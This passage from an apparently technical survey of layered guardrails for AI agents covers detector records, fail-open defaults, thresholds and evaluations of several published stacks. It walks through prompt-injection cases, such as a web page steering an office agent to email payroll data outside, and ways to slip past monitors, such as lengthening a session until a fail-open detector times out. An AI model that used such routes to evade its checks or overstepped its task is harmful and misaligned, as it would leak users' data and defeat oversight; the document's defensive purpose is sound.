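The layers can share a history only if they describe events in the same way. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, a guardrail system for single agents and groups of agents, represent each event as

$$e_t = (\tau_t, s_t, r_t, x_t, c_t),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the type of event, $s_t$ the sender, $r_t$ the receiver, $x_t$ the content and $c_t$ the context. A trajectory detector needs some of that context in fixed fields, above all the order of events, the source of each text and the earlier verdicts. The record for the payroll email could look like this, with illustrative values:

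| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Session and agent | Session 4812, office assistant, payroll clerk's account |
| Order | Event 7, turn 4 |
| Type | Proposed tool call, not yet run |
| Call identifier | c-19 |
| User's request | Summarise the page on new payroll tax rates |
| Tool | Send email |
| Recipient | help@payroll-rates.example; source: web page, event 3, untrusted |
| Body | Table of deductions; source: payroll file, event 6, confidential |
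| Earlier verdicts in the session | Turn 3: restrict; sending data outside needs approval |
| Rule filter | Completed, no match, 0.4 ms |
| Prompt classifier | Completed, 0.45, no alarm, 43 ms |
| Trajectory detector | Completed, 0.86, block, 4.6 ms |
| Versions | Agent's model, tool list, rules and both detectors |

The host should assign the order numbers, because clocks on different machines can disagree. The call identifier links the proposal to its result. In guardscope, the identifier travels with the call and each control copies it into its own log, so Toyoda and colleagues can detect a made-up one. Anthropic's hooks supply identifiers for the session, the call and any subagent (a helper that the main agent starts). The host should file a subagent's calls under the main session, because an attack split between agents could otherwise escape notice.

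The sources are harder to fill in. The host knows which tool returned a text, but the model may copy an address from that text into a later call without recording where it came from. *Agent-Sentry* searches earlier results for the address, which finds exact copies. The record also needs protection, because a log with the full email body would be a second copy of the payroll data. Once the text classifier has finished, it may be enough to keep a label and a hash (a short fingerprint of the text).

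### Verdicts and conflicts

The detector's score has to become an instruction that the host understands, and the available instructions differ between systems.

| System | Run | Give feedback | Wait for a person | Refuse the call | Stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hooks | Allow | Add context after the call | Ask or defer | Deny | Set "continue" to false |
| OpenAI's tool checks | Allow | – | Separate approval step | Reject content | Throw an exception |
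| MAS-Guard | Allow | Reflect | Confirm | Block | – |
| AWS's gateway policies | Permit | – | – | Forbid | – |

None of them can return a verdict that expresses the restriction at turn 3, which lets one call run and limits later ones. The host can instead store the restriction in the session record and ask for approval when the agent next tries to send something outside.

When layers disagree, these systems generally apply the strictest verdict. From strictest to most lenient, Kachuee and colleagues rank the verdicts as block, confirm, reflect and allow, while Anthropic ranks them as deny, defer, ask and allow. AWS's gateway allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and no active policy forbids it. The rule is predictable and needs no further model, but each added layer can only increase the number of interruptions.

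The strictest-verdict rule doesn't cover low scores, for which a detector should return an empty answer and leave the decision to the normal permission checks. In Anthropic's kit, "allow" lets a call run without the confirmation that the framework might otherwise request, so a detector that returned "allow" merely because it had found nothing would remove existing protection.

Anthropic's matching hooks run in parallel and finish in no fixed order. If the prompt classifier and the trajectory detector are separate hooks, the classifier's score for a call may not be ready when the detector runs on that call. The detector can use scores from earlier events, such as the one for the tax page, or a single hook can run the classifier and then the detector.

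### When a layer does not answer

A host that receives no verdict must either run the call or hold it. The first choice, failing open, lets an attack through while the detector is down. The second, failing closed, stops legitimate work. Current products have different defaults:

| Guardrail | What goes wrong | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Agent SDK, function called before a tool | Timeout | Block |
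| The same function | Crash | Normal permission checks continue |
| Claude Code, shell command or web request before a tool | Timeout or crash | Normal permission checks usually continue |
| Gray Swan on LiteLLM | Guardrail error | Continue |
| PromptGuard on LiteLLM | Service unreachable | Block |
| Fiddler on LiteLLM | Service unreachable | Block |
| The same Fiddler guardrail | An internal check fails or times out | Continue |
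| OpenAI's Guardrails library | A check fails to run | Continue |

The entries for the two LiteLLM integrations come from LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* and its page on PromptGuard. A company that switched from one integration to the other without reading the settings would change what happens in an outage. Because Fiddler has separate settings, testing only with the service switched off would give a false sense of security. OpenAI calls its default "fail-safe", although it is the less safe of the two modes against an attack.

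Ordinary programming mistakes can also stop a guardrail from blocking calls. When a shell-command hook in Claude Code exits with code 2, the call is blocked. Exit code 1 usually lets the call continue, even though it is the conventional failure code on Unix systems. Anthropic also warns that a policy hook with a mistyped path never runs. Developers can change the hook's failure setting so that such failures block the call.

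If the detector fails independently on 0.1 per cent of calls, failing closed on every call will interrupt about 2 per cent of 20-call sessions. The host can reduce this by holding only calls that it cannot undo and letting harmless reads continue. Some trajectory detectors become slower as the session grows, so if the host fails open, an attacker could lengthen the session until the detector times out, and then send the email. A time limit helps only if the host treats the timeout as a reason for caution. The host should also set a short limit, since most of Anthropic's hooks can run for ten minutes by default.

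When a guardrail check fails to respond, the host should record that as a separate outcome. If it stored a timeout as a score of zero, the trajectory detector would treat an unchecked page as clean. The log in LiteLLM's *EnkryptAI Guardrails* distinguishes a successful check, an intervention and a failure to respond, and records how long the check took. A fail-open setting should not override a verdict that has arrived. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* applies the setting only when the service is unreachable or the response is invalid, and still enforces a policy block.

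### Thresholds behind another filter

A threshold chosen while the detector ran alone may be wrong once another filter runs before it. Suppose a share $\pi$ of cases are attacks, and the upstream filter misses a share $m$ of them and blocks a share $f$ of harmless cases. The share of attacks among the cases that reach the detector is

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

If one case in 1,000 is an attack, and the prompt filter misses 20 per cent of attacks and flags 2 per cent of harmless cases, about one in 4,900 of the cases that reach the detector is an attack. A detector with the error rates estimated for Yu and Guo's, and errors independent of the filter's, would then raise about 540 false alarms for each real one, up from 111 without the filter. On costs alone, the operator should raise the detector's threshold.

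But the attacks that get past the filter may also be harder to detect. If 800 of 1,000 attacks are obvious and 200 are subtle, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones misses 18 per cent on its own. If the filter first stops all the obvious ones, the detector misses half of the rest. Catching more of those requires a lower threshold, so the two effects call for opposite changes to the threshold, and no fixed correction can replace new measurements.

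A stricter filter also changes harmless sessions. One of Yu and Guo's features is the rate of denied requests, so when the filter denies more harmless calls and the agent retries, the detector's score rises even though the user has done nothing unusual.

The operator should therefore set the threshold using sessions that have passed through the current upstream layers. The operator can get a first estimate by replaying old logs and cutting off each session where the filter would have stopped it. A replay cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so the operator needs live traffic to set the final threshold. The operator also needs staged attacks that get past the filter. Whether a request for human review counts as a catch changes the measured miss rate, so the operator should decide this in advance.

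### Observation mode and the first 30 days

In observation mode, the detector scores live sessions but cannot affect them, while the existing layers keep blocking. AWS's gateway supports this for individual policies. It evaluates log-only policies on the same requests as active ones, but reports their outcomes separately and excludes them from the enforced decision. The setting in AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* instead puts the whole policy engine into log-only mode, so using it to test a new layer would also stop the existing policies from being enforced.

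Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a developer's account of the same product, recommends studying the distribution of scores before choosing a threshold. For a trajectory detector, the operator should count sessions with at least one alarm. Counting every alarm would exaggerate the burden, because a session in observation mode continues after its first alarm and may raise more, while enforcement would have stopped it.

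Guidance from 2026 by specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, calls for at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning the detection rules. Companies should begin with their highest-risk agents, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. Those agents keep running while the data are collected, so the guidance relies on default-deny in the meantime, which means the host refuses any tool call that no policy permits.

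Thirty days of traffic is enough for only some agents. It includes about one monthly payroll run, so the detector gets one example of the legitimate email that is most important for it to recognise, and probably none of the year-end work. An office with 20 sessions a day collects 600 sessions in that time. If none of them triggers an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The operator also cannot measure the miss rate from harmless traffic, however long they collect it.

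AWS's *Agentic security* recommends "living baselines that adapt as agents evolve", and promotes AWS's own monitoring product for this. Automatic updates reduce false alarms when the agent's work changes, but they can also add attack behaviour to the baseline as if it were normal. The same can happen to TraceAegis's profile. The operator should review new patterns before adding them, and keep the old baseline in case the update was a mistake.

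### Retesting after a change

A new model or tool changes what a normal session looks like, and a new tool may also open a path that no hook covers. After either change, the operator should run the detector in observation mode again, replay the staged attacks, and set a new threshold if the scores have changed. The operator can keep enforcing the old threshold during the test, unless the change has made the false alarms intolerable.

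Software updates can change what a detector covers even if the agent stays the same. Since version 2.1.314 of Claude Code, a hook on shell commands has also run for commands the agent starts through a separate monitoring tool. In earlier versions, a detector that relied on that hook had no record of those commands. Toyoda and colleagues found that ActPlane would not load on two of the operating-system kernels they tried, so they fixed the kernel version on the machine that ran it. They also record the exact versions of the agent framework, the control, the test actions and the sensor for every run, so that others can repeat the measurement.

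Toyoda and colleagues also begin every run with an action that the policy must deny, because a program that has started may not yet be enforcing anything. They start measuring only if the control refuses the action and the refusal appears in the log. An operator can run the same test after each update, once for every attachment point. Each test takes one harmless call and would expose a mistyped path, a hook that no longer runs or a log that has stopped recording.

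## Published layered systems and what each layer added

Comparing a full stack against no defence shows whether the stack works, but not whether each layer is worth including. That requires repeating the test with layers switched off. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests for Meta's open-source agent guardrails, and *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) reports them for a stack that protects chat models. Kachuee and colleagues do the same for MAS-Guard. Dewangan and Msahli mostly compare whole configurations of their transport stack. *Persona Guardrail*, which describes a system at the ride-hailing company Uber, tests the system's two stages on separate messages.

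Nearly all the attacks in these tests are fixed, meaning that nobody changed them in response to the defence.

| System | Layers | Test | Results with layers removed | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall | Prompt classifier on incoming text, judge on each action, scanner on generated code | Recordings of ten agent models | Yes, for the first two layers | Fixed |
| MAS-Guard | Local checks inside each agent, system-wide checks at its boundaries | Running agents on six benchmarks | Yes | Fixed |
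| Cognitive Firewall | Three gates before the model answers, one after | Conversations with a chat model | Yes | Fixed, plus 20 aimed at the gates |
| Transport stack | Rules, classifier, constrained model, panel of judges | Simulated traffic messages | No clean comparison | Fixed |
| Persona Guardrail | Input check, output check | 2,180 single messages | No test of both stages on one session | Fixed |

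### LlamaFirewall

LlamaFirewall's first layer is PromptGuard 2, a newer version of Meta's prompt classifier. It scores user messages and tool results as they arrive, and the host drops any page the classifier flags. The second layer, AlignmentCheck, is an LLM judge that runs each time the agent chooses an action. It receives the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the chosen action. It then decides whether that action serves the request. It doesn't receive tool results, which makes it harder for injected text to reach the judge. The third layer, CodeShield, scans the code that the agent writes for insecure patterns.

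In one of Meta's examples, a user asks an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent opens the first site and then one the user never mentioned. AlignmentCheck passes the first action after 0.9 seconds and flags the second after 1.5 seconds.

AlignmentCheck would probably stop the payroll attack through the web page at turn 3. Its instructions give, as an example of misalignment, an agent that opens a user's private notes while summarising the news. Reading the payroll file during a task about public tax rates is much the same. AlignmentCheck would have no basis for flagging the attack if the attacker typed the requests from the clerk's account.

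Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the first two layers on recordings from AgentDojo, in which ten language models had run its 97 tasks, once without an attack and once with a malicious instruction in a tool result. They counted an attack that had succeeded in the recording as stopped if either layer raised an alarm, and a harmless task that the agent had completed as lost if either layer raised an alarm during it.

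| Layers running | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

The two layers together stopped more attacks than either alone, but attack success remained slightly above the 1.2 per cent expected if the layers missed attacks independently. How much a layer adds depends on what is already running. Adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard reduced attack success by 5.8 percentage points and completed tasks by 4.3 points. Adding PromptGuard to AlignmentCheck reduced attack success by only 1.1 points, but it also reduced completed tasks by only 0.4 points. A developer who already runs AlignmentCheck therefore has little reason to leave out PromptGuard.

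The overall loss is about one in ten of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed. Chennabasappa and colleagues call this modest, but it is a lot if attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 sessions contain an attack like the one in the test. About 18 attacks would succeed without a guardrail. PromptGuard would stop ten of them but cause about 720 tasks to fail. Adding AlignmentCheck would stop about six more attacks but cause another 4,300 tasks to fail. For most agents, adding AlignmentCheck is not worthwhile if every alarm ends the task, but it could be if an alarm only leads to a confirmation request.

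The scoring may also overstate the stack's effectiveness, because an alarm anywhere in the recording counts as a successful defence, even if it comes after the harmful call. The test also uses only one style of attack. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge this and add that PromptGuard alone may not be enough against more varied attacks.

PromptGuard 2 deliberately detects only explicit tricks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and leaves the rest to AlignmentCheck. The first version also tried to detect attempts to change an agent's goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. On Meta's private English test, the share of attacks caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate rose from 21.2 per cent with the first version to 97.5 per cent with the second. AUROC fell slightly, from 0.987 to 0.98, so comparing the versions by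 AUROC alone would have hidden this improvement.

AlignmentCheck's contribution depends on the model that runs it. With Llama 4 Maverick, it caught over 83 per cent of attacks on Meta's own benchmark of 600 agent sessions, with a false alarm rate of 2.5 per cent. With Llama 3.2 1B or Llama 3.1 8B, it blocked many attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark, but it also stopped so much legitimate work that the agents became far less useful.

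### LlamaFirewall on newer tests

LlamaFirewall does much worse when 2026 papers use it as a baseline. Kachuee and colleagues ran it with an agent based on GPT-5.6 Terra on six benchmarks, and the average attack success rate fell only from 27.1 to 22.1 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from Agent Security Bench, where the rate fell from 44.6 to 19.6 per cent. That benchmark contains direct and indirect injections, which LlamaFirewall is designed to stop. On the other five, the rate changed by less than three points, and on one it rose slightly.

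Xiong and colleagues similarly found that LlamaFirewall lowered average attack success on Agent-SafetyBench from 51.4 to 46.5 per cent, but also lowered the share of tasks completed safely from 44.5 to 36.6 per cent. On STAC's chains of tool calls, it lowered attack success from 65.0 to 54.5 per cent. SafeHarness, whose cascade sends uncertain calls to a slower check, lowered attack success to 49.1 per cent on Agent-SafetyBench and 50.0 per cent on STAC, and raised safe completions slightly, to 46.6 per cent.

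The agents and attacks in these tests both differ from those in Meta's test, so the results don't show that LlamaFirewall has become less effective over time. More likely, its two layers can't detect many of the newer attacks. PromptGuard looks for explicit tricks in text, so it is unlikely to detect an attack that contains none. AlignmentCheck checks the agent against the user's request, so it is unlikely to detect an attack if the request itself is harmful or if the user asks for each step of a harmful chain. This explanation is untested, because neither paper's main comparison tests LlamaFirewall's layers separately.

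### MAS-Guard: local and system-wide checks

MAS-Guard's local layer runs inside each agent and checks for injections in user messages, injections in tool results, and risky tool calls that the user's request does not support. Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 26 billion parameters, runs all three checks.

The system-wide layer checks what passes between agents, users and tools. It applies fixed rules about which agents may contact each other, what message formats they accept and which capabilities they have. It also checks content by having a language model compare each message with the agent's charter, a written description of what the agent is for.

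In one test session, an agent had to prepare a quiz for one student, but a later request extended the task to every student's individual records. The request passed the local layer and broke none of the fixed rules, but the content check blocked it for going beyond the agent's role.

Kachuee and colleagues switched the layers on and off for the agent based on GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. It leaves out the sixth benchmark, OmniLeak, because almost no attack succeeded there even without a guardrail.

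| Checks running | ACIArena | AgentLeak | Agent Security Bench | OverThink | TAMAS | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 23.1 | 44.6 | 34.5 | 7.6 | 27.1 |
| Local | 23.8 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Fixed rules | 22.3 | 22.8 | 44.7 | 33.4 | 7.3 | 26.4 |
| Content checks | 12.0 | 5.7 | 36.6 | 34.6 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| Local and content | 12.0 | 4.4 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
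| All three | 11.0 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

The results on ACIArena and OverThink are some of the best published evidence that two layers can work against different attacks. On ACIArena, where attacks spread from one agent to another, the content checks halved attack success and the local checks had almost no effect. OverThink attacks hide decoy problems in retrieved text to make the model waste effort on reasoning. The local checks stopped all of them, while the content checks had no effect.

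The last column hides much of this because it averages over all 6,615 attack cases, and 2,324 of them come from OverThink. By that average, the complete system-wide layer on its own lowers attack success only from 27.1 to 22.0 per cent. If the six benchmarks counted equally, it would lower the rate from 22.3 to 15.4 per cent.

The fixed rules had no clear effect. They lowered average attack success by 0.7 points alone and by 0.3 points when added to the other checks, both within the margin of error. They may still be useful, since these benchmarks evidently contain few attacks that break a rule about routes or formats.

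With two other agent models, the full stack lowered attack success from about 31 per cent to 4.2 per cent for one and 8.8 per cent for the other. These results compare the full stack only with having no defence. The stack also had to keep the completion rate on 1,850 harmless tasks above the lower end of the unguarded agent's 95 per cent confidence interval. It did so for all three agents, which rules out a large loss of useful work but not a small one. The table of separate layers gives no completion rates, so any loss can't be traced to a particular layer.

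The content checks may have had an advantage that a company's own checks would lack, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the charters after receiving each benchmark's documentation and some sample cases. The samples did not overlap with the test, but a real operator has no documentation of future attacks.

A stack isn't always the best choice. FIDES is a defence that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. On ACIArena, it allowed 1.2 per cent of attacks, compared with 11.0 per cent for MAS-Guard. On AgentLeak, it allowed none, compared with 5.0 per cent for MAS-Guard. FIDES also met the requirement for useful work on both benchmarks. On Agent Security Bench, however, 39.3 per cent of attacks succeeded against it.

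### The Cognitive Firewall: four gates over a dialogue

The Cognitive Firewall protects a chat model that uses no tools. A separate model, Qwen3 8B, answers four narrow questions about each turn, and any bad answer blocks it. The first three gates run before the chat model replies:

- The intent gate considers what a full answer would give the user, whatever the wording. A question about how to kill a software process therefore passes.
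- The context gate looks for claims of authority that are meant to unlock something, such as a user who poses as the model's developer.
- The consistency gate reads the whole conversation for gradual escalation or a harmful task split into pieces.
- The output gate reads the chat model's reply before the user does.

Guida and colleagues ran every conversation once with blocking switched off and recorded all the verdicts. They then worked out what would have happened without each gate. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, after the slash, the share that the firewall blocked before any harm. The remaining attacks were not blocked but produced nothing harmful. The test used 100 direct requests and 50 conversations of each of the other kinds.

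| Gates running | Direct requests | Gradual escalation | Split requests | Human-written | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 30% / 0% | 74% / 0% | 0% |
| All four | 1% / 92% | 0% / 100% | 2% / 78% | 14% / 86% | 8% |
| Without intent | 1% / 86% | 0% / 100% | 2% / 78% | 14% / 86% | 6% |
| Without context | 1% / 91% | 0% / 100% | 2% / 78% | 14% / 86% | 8% |
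| Without consistency | 1% / 92% | 0% / 72% | 4% / 64% | 16% / 72% | 8% |
| Without output | 2% / 90% | 4% / 96% | 16% / 54% | 32% / 68% | 2% |

Guida and colleagues emphasise the consistency gate, the only gate dedicated to how the conversation develops. It blocks many conversations that would otherwise continue, but removing it let only one more split request and one more human-written attack succeed, out of 50 each, and no additional gradual escalations. In most of the conversations that only this gate blocked, the model would have produced nothing harmful or the output gate would have caught the reply. The output gate prevented far more successful attacks. Removing it let through seven more split requests and nine more human-written attacks.

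Crediting each block to the gate that fired first exaggerates the contribution of early gates. The consistency gate fired first in 48 of the 50 gradual escalations, but the firewall still blocked 36 of the 50 without that gate. For an agent, the nearest equivalent of the output gate is a check on the proposed action.

The early gates still help. On split requests, the first three gates alone blocked 54 per cent, the output gate alone 60 per cent, and all four together 78 per cent. The context gate appears useless in the table only because none of these attacks relied on a false claim of authority. On 16 extra attacks that did, the firewall blocked 12 with the gate and none without it.

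The table also shows no false alarms from the consistency gate, because all the harmless prompts were single messages and the gate does not run on the first message of a conversation. Guida and colleagues acknowledge that its false-alarm rate in ordinary long conversations is unknown. CRA-Net had trouble with harmless ShareGPT chats, which is a reason to measure that rate before using the gate.

Guida and colleagues developed the gates' instructions using conversations from the test sets, but attack success was almost the same on held-back conversations. They also wrote 20 attacks aimed at particular gates, and the firewall stopped 18. This is the only test of any of the five stacks in which the attackers took the defence into account. With only 20 attempts, the true share of such attacks the firewall would stop could be from about 70 to 97 per cent, and people who build a defence may not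 write the strongest attacks against it.

A later layer can seem unimportant only because few attacks reach it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), another defence against jailbreaks, reports a detection rate of 93.1 per cent for its input stage and 93.9 per cent for the whole stack on ChatGLM3-6B, an older chat model. The 0.8-point gain means the later stages caught about one in nine of the attacks the input stage missed. *GuardrailAgent* therefore tests its output stage separately, on prompts that got past the input stage and led to unsafe replies. This is a better test of a final layer, but the result applies only to attacks that this input stage lets through.

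### Primary and secondary controls for transport systems

Dewangan and Msahli began designing their stack by listing the threats. They then assigned each threat a primary and a secondary control, so that no single failure would leave a threat uncovered.

| Threat | Primary control | Secondary control |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Rule filter | Prompt classifier |
| Injection split over two turns | Prompt classifier | Panel of judges |
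| Misuse of tools | Required output format and policy | Limit on the rate of calls |
| Foreign languages and disguised text | Rule filter | Prompt classifier |
| Instructions buried in a long context | Retrieval from signed documents only | Panel of judges |

Filling in a table like this helps developers find gaps, which show up as empty cells, before attackers do. A filled cell is much weaker evidence of protection, because the same disguise may get an attack past both controls. To justify an entry, the developer would have to switch off the primary control and measure how many attacks the secondary one stops.

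In Dewangan and Msahli's tests, the model accepted every direct injection when it had no guardrail. A safety instruction in its prompt lowered the acceptance rate to 96.2 per cent, and rules with a required output format lowered it to 60.3 per cent. Adding the classifier lowered it to 57.2 per cent. The next configuration had all five layers and a rate of 0.0 per cent, but it also had a lower threshold and was tested on two-turn attacks instead of direct ones, so the results don't show how much of the last fall came from the new layers.

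Some of the figures also conflict. The classifier had low miss rates on its own test set, so it should have stopped nearly all the direct injections, but adding it lowered acceptance by only three points. Elsewhere the paper gives 7.3 per cent for rules and classifier together.

The baseline for the two-turn test is also unclear. One reported result is that every unguarded model accepted 3 of 500 attacks (0.6 per cent), but another is that some small models accepted more than 40 per cent. If the lower figure is right, the stack's perfect score is weak evidence that it helps, because zero successes in 500 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6 per cent, the same as with no guardrail.

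### Stacks in daily use

Companies that run such stacks publish more about speed than about errors. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production, and its figures from that use concern CodeShield, which scans code in two stages. The first scan takes about 60 milliseconds and is enough for roughly 90 per cent of cases. The rest get a more thorough scan, which takes about 300 milliseconds. Chennabasappa and colleagues measured CodeShield's accuracy separately, on hand-labelled samples. It found 79 per cent of the insecure code, and 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. They give no miss or false-alarm rates from production for any layer.

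Anthropic's figures for Claude Code's auto mode are more informative because they show the effect of the reasoning step alone on real tool calls. That step reduced false alarms but let more overstepping actions through.

Uber's Persona Guardrail checks the user's request before the agent starts and the answer before the user receives it, but not the tool calls in between. The abstract of *Persona Guardrail* describes the system's production error rates as very low but gives no figure. The paper gives detailed results for a benchmark called PAGE, which tests the input stage on user messages and the output stage on agents' messages. PAGE therefore can't show how many attacks the output stage would catch after the input stage had missed them.

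Uber's team used the benchmark to test how lists of rules, separately and together, affected the classifier. With only a general description of the agent, the classifier wrongly approved 25.0 per cent of the messages it should have blocked. With a list of permitted requests, that rate fell to 9.9 per cent, and after the list was revised, to 4.7 per cent. With only a list of forbidden requests, the rate was 49.0 per cent, because the list covered attacks but not harmless requests outside the agent's job. The classifier caught slightly more with both lists than with the permitted list alone, but false alarms rose from 3.6 to 8.2 per cent and overall accuracy fell from 95.9 to 94.9 per cent.

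The comparison favours the permitted list because Uber's team used that list to decide which benchmark messages counted as acceptable. The team also revised it after studying the list's mistakes on the benchmark, although the paper includes a check on held-out data. The rise in false alarms is easier to trust because we would expect it when either list can block a message.

The team also considered four designs for the classifier: comparing a message with stored examples, fine-tuning a model on each agent's examples, prompting a general language model with the agent's rules, and combining stored examples with a language model. The paper gives their accuracy only as low, medium or high. The prompted language model and the combination were both rated high, and Uber chose the prompted model because it is simpler to maintain and works for new agents without retraining.

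Uber chose a faster model over one that caught more attacks. Its choice, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took a median of 95 milliseconds and approved 99 to 100 per cent of harmless requests, but it approved 15 per cent of a set of general attacks. A related model approved 7 per cent of those attacks and 96 to 99 per cent of harmless requests, but it took 150 milliseconds, which was over Uber's limit. The smallest model was the fastest, at 81 milliseconds, but it blocked between a third and a half of the harmless requests.

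These choices suit the threat Uber had in mind, a malicious customer who can only type messages. They would not help against the web page in the payroll session, where the email goes out between the two checks.

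## Do stacked layers miss the same attacks?

An extra layer improves a stack only if it catches attacks that the other layers miss. The usual argument for layering is based on multiplying the layers' separate miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this is valid only if the layers fail independently. Two studies from 2026 have tried to measure whether real layers fail independently.

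### The exact joint miss rate

Suppose two layers judge the same attacks and miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them. Give each layer a 1 for every miss and a 0 for every catch, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two lists. The share of attacks that both layers miss is then exactly

$$P = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of layer $i$'s list.

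*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the joint miss rate only when the correlation between their misses, $\rho$, is zero. Small correlations matter when miss rates are low. For two layers that each miss 10 per cent, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 1 to 1.9 per cent, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5 per cent. The second layer still helps, but much less than multiplication predicts.

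A low correlation can also be misleading. If one layer misses 5 per cent of attacks and the other misses 50 per cent, $\rho$ cannot exceed 0.23, even if the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses and so adds nothing.

### Shared difficulty and shared mechanism

Layers can miss the same attacks simply because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Yang, whose study of agents' actions is discussed below, traces this point to work on software reliability by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), who showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently written programs fail together. In the table's two invented examples, the layers' errors are independent within each half of the attacks.

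| Attacks | Layer A misses | Layer B misses | Multiplication predicts | Both miss | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half easy (each layer misses 2%), half hard (each misses 38%) | 20% | 20% | 4% | 7.2% | 0.20 |
| Half in one message (A misses 10%, B 50%), half over several steps (A 90%, B 10%) | 50% | 30% | 15% | 7% | −0.35 |

The second row shows the hoped-for result of pairing a prompt classifier with a trajectory detector. Each layer is weak against a different kind of attack, so together they miss fewer attacks than multiplying their miss rates would predict.

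Layers can also miss the same attacks because they work in similar ways. Two classifiers trained on the same public jailbreaks may both overlook a new style of prompt that a different kind of check would easily catch. A developer can fix this by replacing one of the classifiers with that kind of check. Replacing a layer helps much less if the attack is hard for every layer to detect, as it may be when an attacker types ordinary payroll requests from the clerk's account.

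### Rules and judges on 1,119 agent actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint misses on 1,119 labelled actions from the three test sets in the two *AgentTrust* papers (300, 630 and 189 actions). Of these, 560 are dangerous enough to block, 180 deserve only a warning and 379 are harmless. Yang calculated miss rates on the 560 actions that should be blocked.

The five layers are AgentTrust's rule engine, which now has 174 rules, and four LLM judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each layer judges a single action without the rest of the session. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because it often names the threat. The rule engine received the descriptions, but hiding them changed only two of the 560 verdicts.

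| Pair | Separate miss rates | Multiplication predicts | Both miss | Correlation | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) | −0.02 | 2.06 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) | 0.43 | 1.32 |

The last column is Yang's own measure. It gives the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate, if each of them missed the geometric mean $g$ of the real layers' miss rates. For two layers,

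$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}, \qquad g = \sqrt{p_1 p_2}.$$

For the rules and Opus, $g$ is 0.1188, so $n = \ln 0.0125 / \ln 0.1188 = 2.06$. For the two judges, $g$ is 0.1054, so $n = \ln 0.0518 / \ln 0.1054 = 1.32$, which means that adding the second judge gives about a third of the benefit of adding an independent layer.

The minimum value of $n$ can be above 1. When the weaker layer also misses every attack that the better layer misses, $n$ takes its minimum value, $\ln(\min p)/\ln g$. This minimum is 1.00 for the two judges and 1.06 for the rules and Opus, so both results are easy to interpret. For the layers that miss 5 and 50 per cent, it is 1.62, even though the weaker layer catches nothing that the better one misses. Yang therefore reports the minimum next to every result.

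The other pairs follow the same pattern. The rules paired with any one judge are worth 1.80 to 2.13 layers, and any two judges are worth 1.21 to 1.57. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. When Yang added a DeepSeek model on two of the test sets, its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers.

Yang also repeated the test with fixed model versions, which changed some miss rates substantially. Claude Sonnet 5 had missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. The rules paired with a judge still provided more layers (1.80 to 2.39) than two judges did (1.24 to 1.69). Fixing the versions was worthwhile because, in the main test, the provider had answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5 with Opus 4.8. Most of those switches showed up only in a field that records which model replied.

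### The evidence for independence

A correlation near zero doesn't establish that the rules and the judges are independent, because a moderate correlation could go undetected in a sample of 560. Yang tested for independence with the odds ratio, which is the odds that one layer misses an action the other missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the other caught. If the layers are independent, the ratio is 1. It is 15 for Haiku and Opus, and 0.86 for the rules and Opus.

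Before collecting the final verdicts, but after seeing an earlier set, Yang decided to accept independence only if the whole 90 per cent interval lay between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed. For the rules and Opus, the interval ran from 0.37 to 1.79. All four pairs passed a looser test, which required a correlation below 0.30, but Yang rightly discarded it because two judges with an odds ratio of 8.5 also passed. The pairs failed the stricter test mostly because the sample was too small. Even two truly independent layers with the same miss rates as the rules and Opus would need about 1,600 dangerous actions for an 80 per cent chance of passing.

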